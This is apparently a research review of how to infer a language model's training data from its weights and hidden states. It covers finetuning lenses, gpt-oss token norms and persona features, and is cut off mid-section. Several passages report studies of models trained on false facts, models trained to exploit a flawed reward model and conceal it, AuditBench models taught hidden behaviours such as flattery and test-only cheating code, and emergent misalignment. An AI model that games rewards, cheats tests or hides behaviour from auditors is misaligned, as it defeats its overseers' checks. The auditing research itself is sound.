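One of the hidden subjects was cake baking. The researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that presented false baking tips as professional technique. The tips were to bake cakes at 450°F, use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and put the cake in the freezer as soon as it leaves the oven.

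They finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on these documents. When they applied the lens, the Patchscope produced "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". They also steered the model and asked it for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Its response began with the title "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

The agent concluded that the finetuning was for technical culinary instruction, with scientific cooking terms and the language of recipes. This answer, which scored a 3, describes the subject well, and the agent reached it from web pages unrelated to baking. But the published extract mentions only "thermal techniques", not an oven at 450°F or frozen butter, so the description would fit 40,000 documents of excellent baking advice equally well.

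As with the link between marriage and wealth, an analyst can see the theme but not what the writers claimed about it. Another hidden subject was a false account that Kansas voters had accepted an amendment removing abortion rights, when in fact they rejected it. An analyst who recovered only "Kansas" and "abortion" would miss the falsehood, which was the reason for writing the documents.

### How often the agent was right

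The 33 models came from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty learned false facts from documents like those about cakes. Six learned from harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six learned a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word. The last one learned from lists of numbers.

Minder and colleagues compared the agent with one that had no access to the lens. The second agent could also send prompts to both models, and it received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests.

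| Agent | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For the models trained on documents, a score of 2 requires only the rough subject. In the scoring guide's example, the documents are about why productivity rose at Mercedes, and "business strategy" would be enough. A score of 4 requires about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. So with the lens, the agent nearly always found the broad subject but usually missed the details.

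The 1% figure is puzzling, since one model out of 33 would already be 3%, but it may count the five runs on each model separately. The comparison agent hardly ever succeeded, so one or two more successes would greatly change the ratio behind the abstract's claim that the lens makes the agent over 30 times better at finding details.

The large gap at the lower bar is more convincing, and it persisted with a weaker version of GPT-5 as the agent. That agent scored at least 2 on 97% of the models with the lens and five prompts, compared with 12% with 50 prompts and no lens. This was a single run, and the weaker agent scored at least 4 on 60% of the models, twice as many as the stronger one, which suggests that the exact percentages are not very stable.

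The agent without the lens did very well on the guessing-game models because their replies include explicit statements that they are playing a game. Looking inside a model adds little when asking it a simple question produces the answer.

### Why unrelated text reveals the subject

Training a model on cake documents affects how it processes even unrelated text, such as the first words of a football report. Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. Because every finetuning document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by shifting all its hidden states towards cakes, whatever the text. Finetuning would penalise this shortcut only if the data included documents on other subjects.

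They tested this by removing the shift. While the finetuned model processed a text, they took the part of each hidden state that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the same part from the original model. In the football example, the reading for cooking would go from 1.1 back to 0.2, and everything at right angles to that direction would stay the same. If the explanation is correct, the replacement should make the model worse at predicting the finetuning documents and better at predicting ordinary web text.

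The first prediction held in all three models they tested. The second held for the Qwen and Llama models, but not for Gemma 3 1B, where the replacement made predictions on web text slightly worse. Replacing other directions also made Gemma's predictions worse, probably because finetuning had changed its hidden states so much that any mixture with the original ones was harmful. In the other two models, replacements along randomly chosen differences had almost no effect, so interfering with the hidden states doesn't by itself explain the result.

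This shows that the shift helps the model predict the finetuning text. It doesn't quite show that the documents' shared subject causes the shift, since testing that requires changing the documents.

### What happens when the training text is mixed

Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. In this mixture, a shift towards cakes makes predictions worse on all the unrelated text, so the model has to learn when cakes are relevant.

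Even 4,000 web documents, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, weakened the trace significantly, and in Llama 3.2 1B the trace fell to the level of the baselines. At a ratio of 1 to 1, no agent averaged a score above 2. At 1 to 2, the steered text was hardly more similar to the finetuning documents than the baselines were.

The researchers also measured how far each model accepted the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison between a true and a false account. Acceptance fell along with the trace in Llama, but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. So a model can learn what a set of documents claims while leaving little trace that the lens can detect. Even at 1 to 2, a trace too weak to read remained, because removing the shift still harmed predictions on the finetuning documents about half as much as it did in the undiluted models.

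These ratios suggest that the lens would work poorly on a large corpus. At 1 to 1, half the documents are about a single subject, a far larger share than any theme would have in a corpus of web pages, books and code. The lens detects a shift that is present in every text. If a model represents a theme only when the input relates to it, the theme will mostly disappear in an average over 10,000 unrelated pages, although a probe given sentences about that theme might still detect it.

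Results from ordinary finetuning are consistent with this. Chat tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on a wide range of requests. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to three models before and after chat tuning and found no clear trace, except at a single token position in Qwen3 1.7B. The words there included seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition" and "on this basis". They may reflect the chat data, but the researchers didn't have that data to check.

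They also examined three models that other researchers had finetuned to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. These datasets are narrower than chat data but more varied than 40,000 documents about cake. The trace was almost absent, yet the agent could describe the finetuning in some cases. With the lens and no prompts, it did better than the other agent did with 50 prompts, but letting it send five prompts removed most of this advantage. It often mentioned the right subject at first, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to the models, which it could only reach through text.

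Another experiment shows that the strength of a trace is a poor guide to how much training text produced it. For five false facts and two model families, the researchers subtracted the hidden states of the model before chat tuning, instead of those of the chat model. The difference then included the effects of both the chat tuning and the later finetuning on documents. The agent did about as well as before, so the broad chat tuning had not hidden the narrow subject. An analyst who compared two releases of a model this way might learn a lot about one small, uniform dataset used near the end of training and almost nothing about the rest of the training data.

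### Other ways to compare the two models

The agent without the lens could only chat with the models, but there are better methods that don't use hidden states. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens. Its experiments covered the same range of dilution, from no added text to a ratio of 1 to 2. At every ratio, the method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an agent make better guesses.

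The result fits the original study, in which Minder and colleagues found that the words from the lens became more relevant in later layers and were most relevant in the last one, just before the model computes its output scores. For finding the subject of a finetuning dataset, being able to compare with the original model may therefore matter more than access to the middle layers. Steering, however, worked best in the middle layers.

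*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies the logit lens to the difference in hidden states at every layer. It also tests a variant that first estimates how a shift at one layer would change the final hidden state, then turns that estimated change into words, so it doesn't assume that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the final one.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activation difference in natural language instead of listing tokens. Its prompts never mention the secret word or provoke the trained behaviour, so they can't reveal the answer. These descriptions are easier to understand than a list like "Culinary, masterful, art", but the model that writes them may add details of its own.

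### Cats in lists of numbers

It is harder to say what counts as being in the data for the model trained on lists of numbers. This model is an example of subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. They have a model with some preference, such as for a particular animal, write lists of numbers, and then finetune a second model on those lists. The second model acquires the same preference, even though a person reading the lists would find only numbers.

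Minder and colleagues applied the lens to a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats in this way. The Patchscope ranked "cat" fifth among the most likely tokens, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. An arrow was by far the most likely token, probably because the prompt contained arrows. Steering gave a clearer result, with the request for a joke about a barista and a physicist now producing "a cozy cat coffee". The agent identified the preference for cats without sending any prompts, and one of its descriptions received the full 5 points.

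This finding is correct about the model. But an analyst who had no access to the finetuning data and used the lens to infer its topic would report a collection of texts about cats, when none of the documents is about cats.

The lists of numbers must contain some hidden information about which animal the model that wrote them preferred. The original model did not prefer cats as strongly, and the only thing added was the lists. If a model that preferred owls had written them, the trained model would presumably have preferred owls.

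However, Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when the two models had different base models, so the lists alone are not enough to produce it. The lists are like a message in a book cipher, where each number stands for a word in a particular book. A reader needs both the numbers and the right edition of the book to recover the message.

The cats therefore come from the data and the original model together. Subtracting the original model's hidden states removes what that model would have computed on the same input, but not the effect of its weights on how the new data change the model.

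In the cake example, this makes little difference. Any model that can read English would probably learn something about cakes from 40,000 documents about them, and a person can confirm the topic by reading a few. The same check would fail on the numbers, so an analyst can say that finetuning moved a model towards cats but needs further evidence to say that the finetuning text was about cats. The evidence comes from a single model, the only openly available one that Minder and colleagues found to have a reliable preference, so we don't know how often the lens would detect a preference learned in this way.

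### Finding substitute data with the weights

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's weights instead of its hidden states. The analyst has the weights from before and after finetuning and a large public collection of text, but not the finetuning data. The analyst tries to choose documents from the collection that would change the original model in the same way as the secret data did.

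Their method calculates how training on each candidate document would move the weights. It then builds up a set of documents whose combined movement points in the same direction as the actual change. To see why the combination matters, imagine a model with only two weights, and suppose finetuning changed them by (3, 2). There are three candidate documents:

| Document | Movement of the weights |
|---|---|
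| A | (2, 0) |
| B | (2, 0.1) |
| C | (0, 2) |

The dot product of each movement with the actual change is 6 for A, 6.2 for B and 4 for C. The two highest-scoring documents are A and B, but their combined movement of (4, 0.1) hardly changes the second weight. A and C together give (2, 2), which is much closer to the direction of the actual change.

The same thing happened with real models. The researchers finetuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four categories, then tried to replace the news articles with 1,000 passages chosen from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The finetuned model supplied a category for each passage. Here is how accurately a new model sorted news after training on the chosen passages:

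| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passages ranked one by one | 48% |
| Random passages | 65% |
| Passages chosen for their combined effect | 80% |
| The real news articles | 88% |

This is an impressive use of the weights, but it does not address the question about themes. The chosen passages came from an encyclopedia, so someone who read them to learn about the secret data would not discover that it consisted of news. The subjects might overlap, since the passages had to help a model tell the four categories apart, but the method selects passages for their effect on the weights rather than their resemblance to the secret data.

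Morris and colleagues also measured how closely the chosen passages resembled the real news articles, using a distance that is smaller when the sentences in two collections have more similar meanings. The distance from the real articles was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for the chosen ones. Replacing all the chosen passages with real articles lowered it to 0.685. A simpler selection method chose passages that were slightly closer to the real articles, at 1.06, but they gave an accuracy of only 63%, so passages that resemble the real articles more closely are evidently not always better substitutes for them.

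In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues finetuned Llama models to predict general text instead of categories. With the larger model, the documents their method selected gave a perplexity of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random documents and 2.0 for the real data. But all the selection methods scored almost the same on the measures of similarity. Morris and colleagues think this is because the candidate documents already closely resembled the real data. They may be right, in which case the experiment can't show whether the method would find the right subject in a more varied collection.

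The method is more promising when the public collection contains the secret documents. As the researchers increased the share of secret documents from about 10% to about 90%, the selected set became more similar to the real data and more useful for training. We would expect some of this improvement anyway, because even a random selection would contain more real documents. Still, the result suggests that weights could help narrow down which of many available documents a developer might have used, which the lens doesn't do.

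### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In all these tests, the analyst looks for a subject, but an auditor more often wants to find a behaviour that the developer doesn't know about or that the model conceals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made a game of this search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the researchers trained a model using an exploitable reward model, then compared how well different auditing techniques helped diagnose the problem. A reward model scores answers during training, and theirs had flaws that earned high scores for bad answers. The trained model learned to exploit these flaws, and further training taught it to hide this.

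Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams could use sparse autoencoders and also search the training data, so their results are weak evidence about what features alone can reveal. A team that saw a suspicious feature could confirm its suspicion by finding a matching document, which isn't possible when the corpus is secret.

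*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) separates the techniques more cleanly. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being sceptical of AI regulation. Half the models learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other half from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers also trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour. A language model then acted as the auditor, using ordinary conversation and one additional tool. It had ten guesses at the behaviour in each run.

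With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. A sparse autoencoder tool helped little overall. It listed the features most active on 50 general prompts, after a language model had removed the positions where the features had no common theme. Unlike the lens, it did not subtract anything, so many of the features could have come from the prompts or from Llama's earlier training.

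The one clear success was with a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. With the autoencoder, the auditor was correct in eight of 16 runs, up from one. Features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government revealed the subject of the documents, which led the auditor to ask the model about particular laws until the bias appeared. But three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 correct runs.

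In another case, a relevant feature was active, but the auditor missed its significance. The model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The feature responded to the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, which is closely related to this cheating. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tried the specific situation in which the model cheats.

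The most successful tool didn't use hidden states. A second language model wrote varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, without the conversation format. This raised the auditor's success rate to 58% overall. On the models that had learned from documents, the rate reached 87% with one kind of training against confession and 83% with the other. These models had learned the content by predicting plain documents, so it makes sense that they would reproduce it when generating plain text.

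Models trained on conversations were harder to audit. When these models had also received the stronger training against confession, nine of the twelve tools lowered the auditor's success rate compared with only talking to the model, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

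## Observations of models whose training data are undisclosed

In the auditing experiments, the researchers could look up the right answer. Outsiders can't do that for most commercial models, so their evidence has to come from the model itself and from whatever the developer publishes.

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models but not their training data. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the data only as trillions of tokens of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge, with some harmful content filtered out. Six weeks later, Lennart Finke used the weights to argue in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) that this text included phrases from adult websites.

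### The length of a token's vector

A model stores each token's starting vector as a row in a table. In gpt-oss, the table has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers. The rows are weights, so an analyst can study them without giving the model any text.

Finke calculated the length (L2 norm) of every row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a length of 5. Training changes the rows from their random starting values, so the length of a token's row partly reflects those changes.

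A histogram of the lengths showed a separate group of about 936 very short vectors, with lengths around 2. They belong to tokens that OpenAI had reserved for special purposes, to certain single bytes (the units in which computers store text) and to one garbled sequence of bytes. Several of these bytes never occur in correctly encoded text, so we would expect them to be missing from any training corpus. At the other end of the histogram are tokens with lengths above 200:

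| Token | Length |
|---|---|
| "accordingly" | 246.7 |
| "code" | 243.7 |
| "The" | 233.2 |
| A word in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus | 213.8 |
| Chinese for "only fine things here" | 212.4 |
| Chinese for "daily good lottery" | 206.6 |

Finke suggests that words like "accordingly" and "code" have long vectors because of training on reasoning and programming. He found the Chinese spam phrases more puzzling, because he expected tokens rarely seen in training to have short vectors.

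### Objections to reading the lengths

Finke explained the short vectors by weight decay, which would gradually shrink the vectors of tokens that were never used in training. A commenter on Hacker News objected that developers normally exempt token vectors from weight decay, and gave the open-source program minGPT as an example. Another reader objected that many factors affect a vector's length, and recommended experiments that change one factor at a time. This reader also asked whether gpt-oss uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them.

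The model card doesn't mention weight decay, but it does help show whether the model uses the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. It lists 1.16 billion weights for the two jobs together, which is about 2 × 201,088 × 2,880, so the model appears to have a separate set for each. With a shared set, training keeps adjusting the vector of an unused token to make the token less likely as a prediction. With separate sets, the vector for reading a token gets no such adjustment unless the token appears in the text.

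Weight decay therefore isn't needed to explain the short vectors. A vector of 2,880 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.037 has a length of about 2, so these vectors may still have their initial values, or they may have started longer and decayed. In both cases the tokens were probably unused. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for another of Finke's suggestions, to estimate the number of training steps from how much the short vectors had shrunk.

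We can't infer from the long vectors how common a phrase was. "The" is one of the most common words in English, but its vector is only about 13% longer than the one for "daily good lottery". One possible reason is that Adam, a popular training algorithm, scales each update by the size of recent ones, which can make updates for rare tokens unusually large. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used.

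But if all the vectors started at similar lengths, something must have made the Chinese ones 100 times as long as the unused ones. Because the model has separate sets of input and output vectors, that requires the tokens to appear in the training text. The lengths are therefore fairly good evidence that gpt-oss encountered these phrases at some point, though not of how often.

### Asking the models about the phrases

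GPT-5's weights are not public, but it uses nearly the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so Finke could test it on the same tokens. A model receives a token as a number rather than as characters, so if the token never appeared in training, the model cannot infer its meaning from its parts.

Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked five models to translate each one and name its language. The models were GPT-5, two smaller versions of it, and both sizes of gpt-oss. Each model had four attempts per token. Of the 49 tokens listed in his table, GPT-5 was right every time on 18, and all five models failed every attempt on 11. The phrases that every model recognised at least once include one that means "watch explicit videos free".

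A correct translation is good evidence that training included the token, because such a phrase would be very hard to guess. Finke used Claude 4 as a control, and it always answered correctly. However, Claude comes from another company and probably splits these phrases into smaller, familiar tokens. The control therefore shows that the questions could be answered, but not how a model performs on a token it has never encountered.

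Finke concludes that the phrases no model recognised were unlikely to be in the training data. This seems too strong, since those tokens also have long vectors in gpt-oss. A model might see a phrase a few times, or only in a list of similar phrases, without learning what it means.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. GPT-4o could repeat 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of those from spam, gambling and pornography. GPT-4 Turbo, whose vocabulary has no such tokens, could repeat all the phrases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in the first stage of GPT-4o's training and absent from the later stages.

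### From a phrase to its source

Finke's evidence is relevant to three claims that are easy to confuse: that a phrase was in the tokenizer's training text, that it was in the model's training text, and that it came from adult or gambling websites.

The claim about the tokenizer is almost certain because a long Chinese phrase can only become a token if it was common in the text used to build the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, the method OpenAI uses, starts with single bytes. It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in that text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If "mar" and "ried" often appear side by side, "married" eventually becomes a token.

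Developers can build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, or filter the text in between. According to OpenAI, the gpt-oss tokenizer is an extended version of the one for GPT-4o, which came out more than a year earlier. We can therefore infer little about the training data for gpt-oss from its vocabulary alone. The claim that the gpt-oss models were trained on the phrases depends on the long vectors and the correct translations. For GPT-5, it depends on the translations alone.

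The claim about websites is the weakest. Finke noticed that the recognised phrases tended to get more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The correlation between the number of results and correct answers was 0.448. Some of the results were spam, but others were lists of phrases for content moderators to block, so a model could have learned the name of an adult website from one of these lists without training on the website itself. Finke acknowledges that phrases with many results on GitHub may also be more common everywhere else.

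The gambling phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary may also have come from ordinary websites. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page in mC4, a public training corpus, with gambling spam at the top and bottom. One of the phrases appeared 67 times on that page. A filter that removed every gambling site might still have let the page through.

These observations are consistent with the model card. OpenAI describes filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous information about biosecurity, but doesn't claim to have removed adult material or spam.

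### Estimating how much spam a corpus contained

Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate the amount of such text from the vocabulary alone. A panel of six experts labelled the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have more than two Chinese characters and classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 with adult content. The rest include harmless phrases such as "watch online", which the panel counted because they are typical of spam.

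This percentage describes the vocabulary, not the corpus. A phrase becomes a token only if it is common and always worded the same way, and spam fits that description much better than ordinary prose. Differences between vocabularies can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lack of polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary may indicate a clean corpus, but some vocabularies contain few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3's six polluted tokens make up 5.77% of its long Chinese tokens, which implies that it has only about 100.

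To get from tokens to amounts of text, the researchers use the order in which the tokenizer created the tokens. Common tokens generally come first and get low numbers. Merullo and colleagues estimated frequencies from a model's internal structure, whereas this method needs only the token's number i:

F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

F is the token's frequency, and the researchers fit a and b to public corpora, where they can count token frequencies. If b were −1, a token with twice another's number would be half as common. The points don't lie on a single line, so they fit a middle estimate and upper and lower bounds.

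The researchers tested whether bounds from one corpus worked on another. For three of the four corpora, at least 96% of the polluted tokens fell inside the bounds, but for Dolma only 60% to 69% did when the bounds came from a different corpus. The researchers chose the bounds to enclose nearly all the points in the original corpus, so the high figures are less impressive than they seem.

The test on mC4 is more informative. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted, and the true figure was 2.14%. An estimate that is almost 50% too high is still useful for judging whether a corpus has a lot of spam or hardly any. The method was less accurate at estimating how much of the pollution belonged to each category, such as gambling or adult content.

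For GPT-4o, researchers started with token number 185,946, the name of a Japanese adult film actress. They used a formula to estimate that her name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese training data. They then measured how much of a typical web page about her consists of her name, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data.

As a check, they added pages about her to the Pile until those pages made up 0.5% of the mixture, and built a new tokenizer from it. Her name became token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's tokenizer. This agreement supports the estimate less than it appears to, because the Pile is mostly English and the 0.5% estimate covers only the Chinese part of GPT-4o's data. If a tenth of that data were Chinese, the estimate would correspond to 0.05% of the whole.

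The paper also claims that her name appeared about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", which is token number 188,633. Her name's token number is so close to this that the formula should give almost equal frequencies for the two. The factor of 2.6 seems to come from the researchers weighting each token by its length, since her name has five characters and the greeting has two. If so, the name took up more text but did not appear much more often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify their estimates for GPT-4o.

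### Persona features and the texts that activate them

Tokens are fixed strings, so they reveal phrases more readily than themes. OpenAI's own researchers have used features to look for themes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studies the causes of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes becomes malicious in general. For instance, GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code or incorrect car advice may recommend robbing a bank to someone who needs money.

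Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on hidden states from GPT-4o before its chat training. They collected these states on text from the model's pretraining data, the large corpus used in the first stage of training. Then they compared the features' activations on 44 prompts before and after finetuning the model, and selected the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most. They steered the model with each of these and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment seen after finetuning.

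The most effective was feature 10, which they call the "toxic persona". Steering the original model with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering against it reduced misalignment in the finetuned models. The feature also activated strongly on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules.

To find out what the feature represented, Wang and colleagues looked at the passages that activated it most. In one published example, German airmen from the Second World War joke about firing on mansions. Another is a satirical history in which Texas brings back slavery, and a third reports on an award for sexist remarks. The researchers describe the pattern as quotes from morally questionable characters. They propose that GPT-4o may have learned various personas during pretraining, including bad ones, and that finetuning on bad advice then amplified the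 bad ones.

The experiments support the second half of this explanation well. Steering with feature 10 made GPT-4o better at predicting the incorrect advice, even without finetuning, which clearly explains why finetuning would increase the feature's activation. The autoencoder learned its features from the model before chat training, so pretraining also plausibly produced something like this persona.

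The evidence about which training texts produced the feature is much weaker. A feature's strongest examples show what activates it in the trained model, not which texts it was learned from. A marriage feature learned from novels would also activate on wedding announcements from a newspaper that was not in the training data. The examples also depend on which collection of texts is searched, as they did for the neurons in BERT. The published passages come from WebText, an older public dataset that, according to a footnote, was not used to train the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues work at OpenAI and could search the pretraining data itself, but even a passage from that corpus might activate the feature without having helped to create it.

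### Training on the retrieved texts

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the connection by training on such texts. They used four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they substituted a million web pages from an open corpus, divided equally among 24 topics. They ranked the pages by average activation for each of 23 features that could cause misalignment.

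The top pages were often about villains, manipulation and domination, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites and first-person accounts of abuse. Sarcasm features responded to pages that shared a mocking tone but covered many unrelated topics. In some of these cases, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top 1,000 pages, so an analyst who counted topics would have missed the pattern.

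Finetuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 pages increased that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. But the pages did not reliably make the models malicious. The researchers prepared three versions of the training data and counted how many answers were misaligned and how many were incoherent. The figures for Gemma 3 27B at the highest learning rate are:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
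|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages, lightly cleaned and paired with a prompt | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| New prompts and answers that a model wrote from the retrieved pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| New prompts and answers that a model wrote from random pages | 3.96% | not above 10% |

The comparison between the last two rows suggests that the content of the retrieved pages matters. The low figure for the pages themselves is harder to interpret, because web pages are poor examples of how to answer a question and the models became incoherent, which may have hidden other effects. Wang and colleagues similarly found that feature 10 in GPT-4o was not very active after finetuning on human-written text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of creating a new one, and that model-written text does this more efficiently.

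Even a complete success would have shown only that these pages can strengthen an existing feature, which different pages might have created. Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. They say the direct test is to add or remove such pages during pretraining, which they could not afford.

### Tracing a behaviour to faulty examples

The clearest recent case comes from Anthropic, which could search its own training data. In 2026, its paper *natural language autoencoders* reported that an early version of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. A new tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

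The tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state h into a description z in ordinary sentences, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the hidden state from the description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. This resembles the objective for a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of a list of active features.

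*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, gives the example of a despairing message in English from someone awake at 3 a.m. with a glass of vodka, whose mother was asleep in the next room. The model replied in Russian. Descriptions of its hidden states before the reply repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user's first language was Russian, starting before the word "vodka". Changing the drink to champagne did not remove the idea.

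This led the researchers to a set of finetuning examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. A model trained on these would learn to detect signs that an English message came from a speaker of another language and reply in that language.

The explanation fits the behaviour very well, and the researchers found it in real training data rather than in a substitute collection. The internal evidence supplied only part of it, because the descriptions mentioned a Russian speaker but not a batch of half-translated examples. The researchers connected the two by searching the data. Removing the examples and retraining the model would best test whether they caused the behaviour.

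The search also mattered because the descriptions are not very reliable. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that they include false claims about the input text, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also added unsupported details.

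The objective helps to explain this, because the reconstructor can recover a hidden state from a false description. If the verbalizer always writes "a wedding in June" when the text is about a wedding in May, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this by having a model score true descriptions against false ones. True descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other hidden states. They won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of themselves that contained one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%.

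Details in a description can also come from the verbalizer's own training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that both parts of the autoencoder are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, so the descriptions may reflect how Claude tends to interpret text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* presents its findings about Claude as case studies and confirms them by other means. Confirming the finding about the Russian replies required access to Anthropic's finetuning data. An outsider with the same descriptions could have guessed that something in the data encouraged the model to infer a user's first language, but could not have determined whether it was half-translated examples or, say, genuine conversations in which people switched languages.

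## Model features compared with direct ways of reading a corpus

Anthropic's researchers could explain the Russian replies because they could search the finetuning data. An analyst with that access could also count words, look up phrases or read a sample of the documents, so it isn't obvious why they should use features. Several studies have tried features and direct methods on the same text.

### Counting and searching

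An analyst who wants the PMI of marriage and wealth can get the counts from a search tool like the one that *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes for public training corpora. The tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much as a book's index lists pages. To find the documents with both "marriage" and "fortune", it keeps those that are on both words' lists. It also accepts longer queries, such as "marriage" with either "fortune" or "dowry".

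The corpora in that study include the Pile, with 211 million documents, and the English part of mC4, with 3.9 billion. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language, scanned 12 public corpora with 20 parallel processes and labelled more than 16 terabytes of compressed records. A program can therefore process a whole corpus that is too large for anyone to read. But researchers can't count what is in a corpus that is kept secret, and even a public corpus may only be a stand-in for a model's actual training data. GPT-2, for instance, was not trained on the exact version of OpenWebText that *What's In My Big Data?* examines.

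Counting words also finds only the words the analyst chooses. A count of obvious wealth words would miss "He had four thousand a year", and a count of marriage words might include "engaged", which often has nothing to do with marriage.

Another kind of search starts from a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces what a model writes back to trillions of tokens of training text. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the tool relies on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to one another. A search can rule out half the list at each step, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The tool finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the corpus, then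 ranks the documents that contain them.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. In preliminary tests on computer code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it was 30 to 45 percentage points worse on a score for how high the true source ranked. Every renamed variable interrupts a match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many documents. Themes are even harder to trace this way, since two novels can describe marrying for money without sharing five consecutive words. A match also shows only where the words occur, which may not be where the model learned them.

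### Topic models

A topic model looks for themes without a list of search terms. The best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. Here are two topics in a tiny vocabulary:

| | wedding | bride | pounds | rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Topic 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

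Suppose a letter has 40 words from this vocabulary and is 75% topic 1. We would expect "wedding" 18 times (0.75 × 0.6 × 40), "bride" 12 times, and "pounds" and "rent" 5 times each.

LDA does this calculation in reverse. It starts with the word counts for every document and searches for topics and mixtures that would make those counts likely. "Wedding" and "bride" end up in the same topic because they tend to appear in the same documents. The analyst chooses the number of topics and usually names each one after looking at its most probable words.

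LDA's topic mixtures show roughly how common each topic is and which documents contain the most of it. Hidden states are a poor guide to both when the text is missing. But LDA ignores word order, so it represents "She married for money, not love" and "She married for love, not money" identically.

An analyst can also give documents to a language model and ask it to describe the recurring themes. The model takes word order into account and can recognise a theme expressed in different words. However, a large corpus won't fit into a single prompt, so the analyst has to choose a sample or combine the answers from many batches.

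### Counting features instead of words

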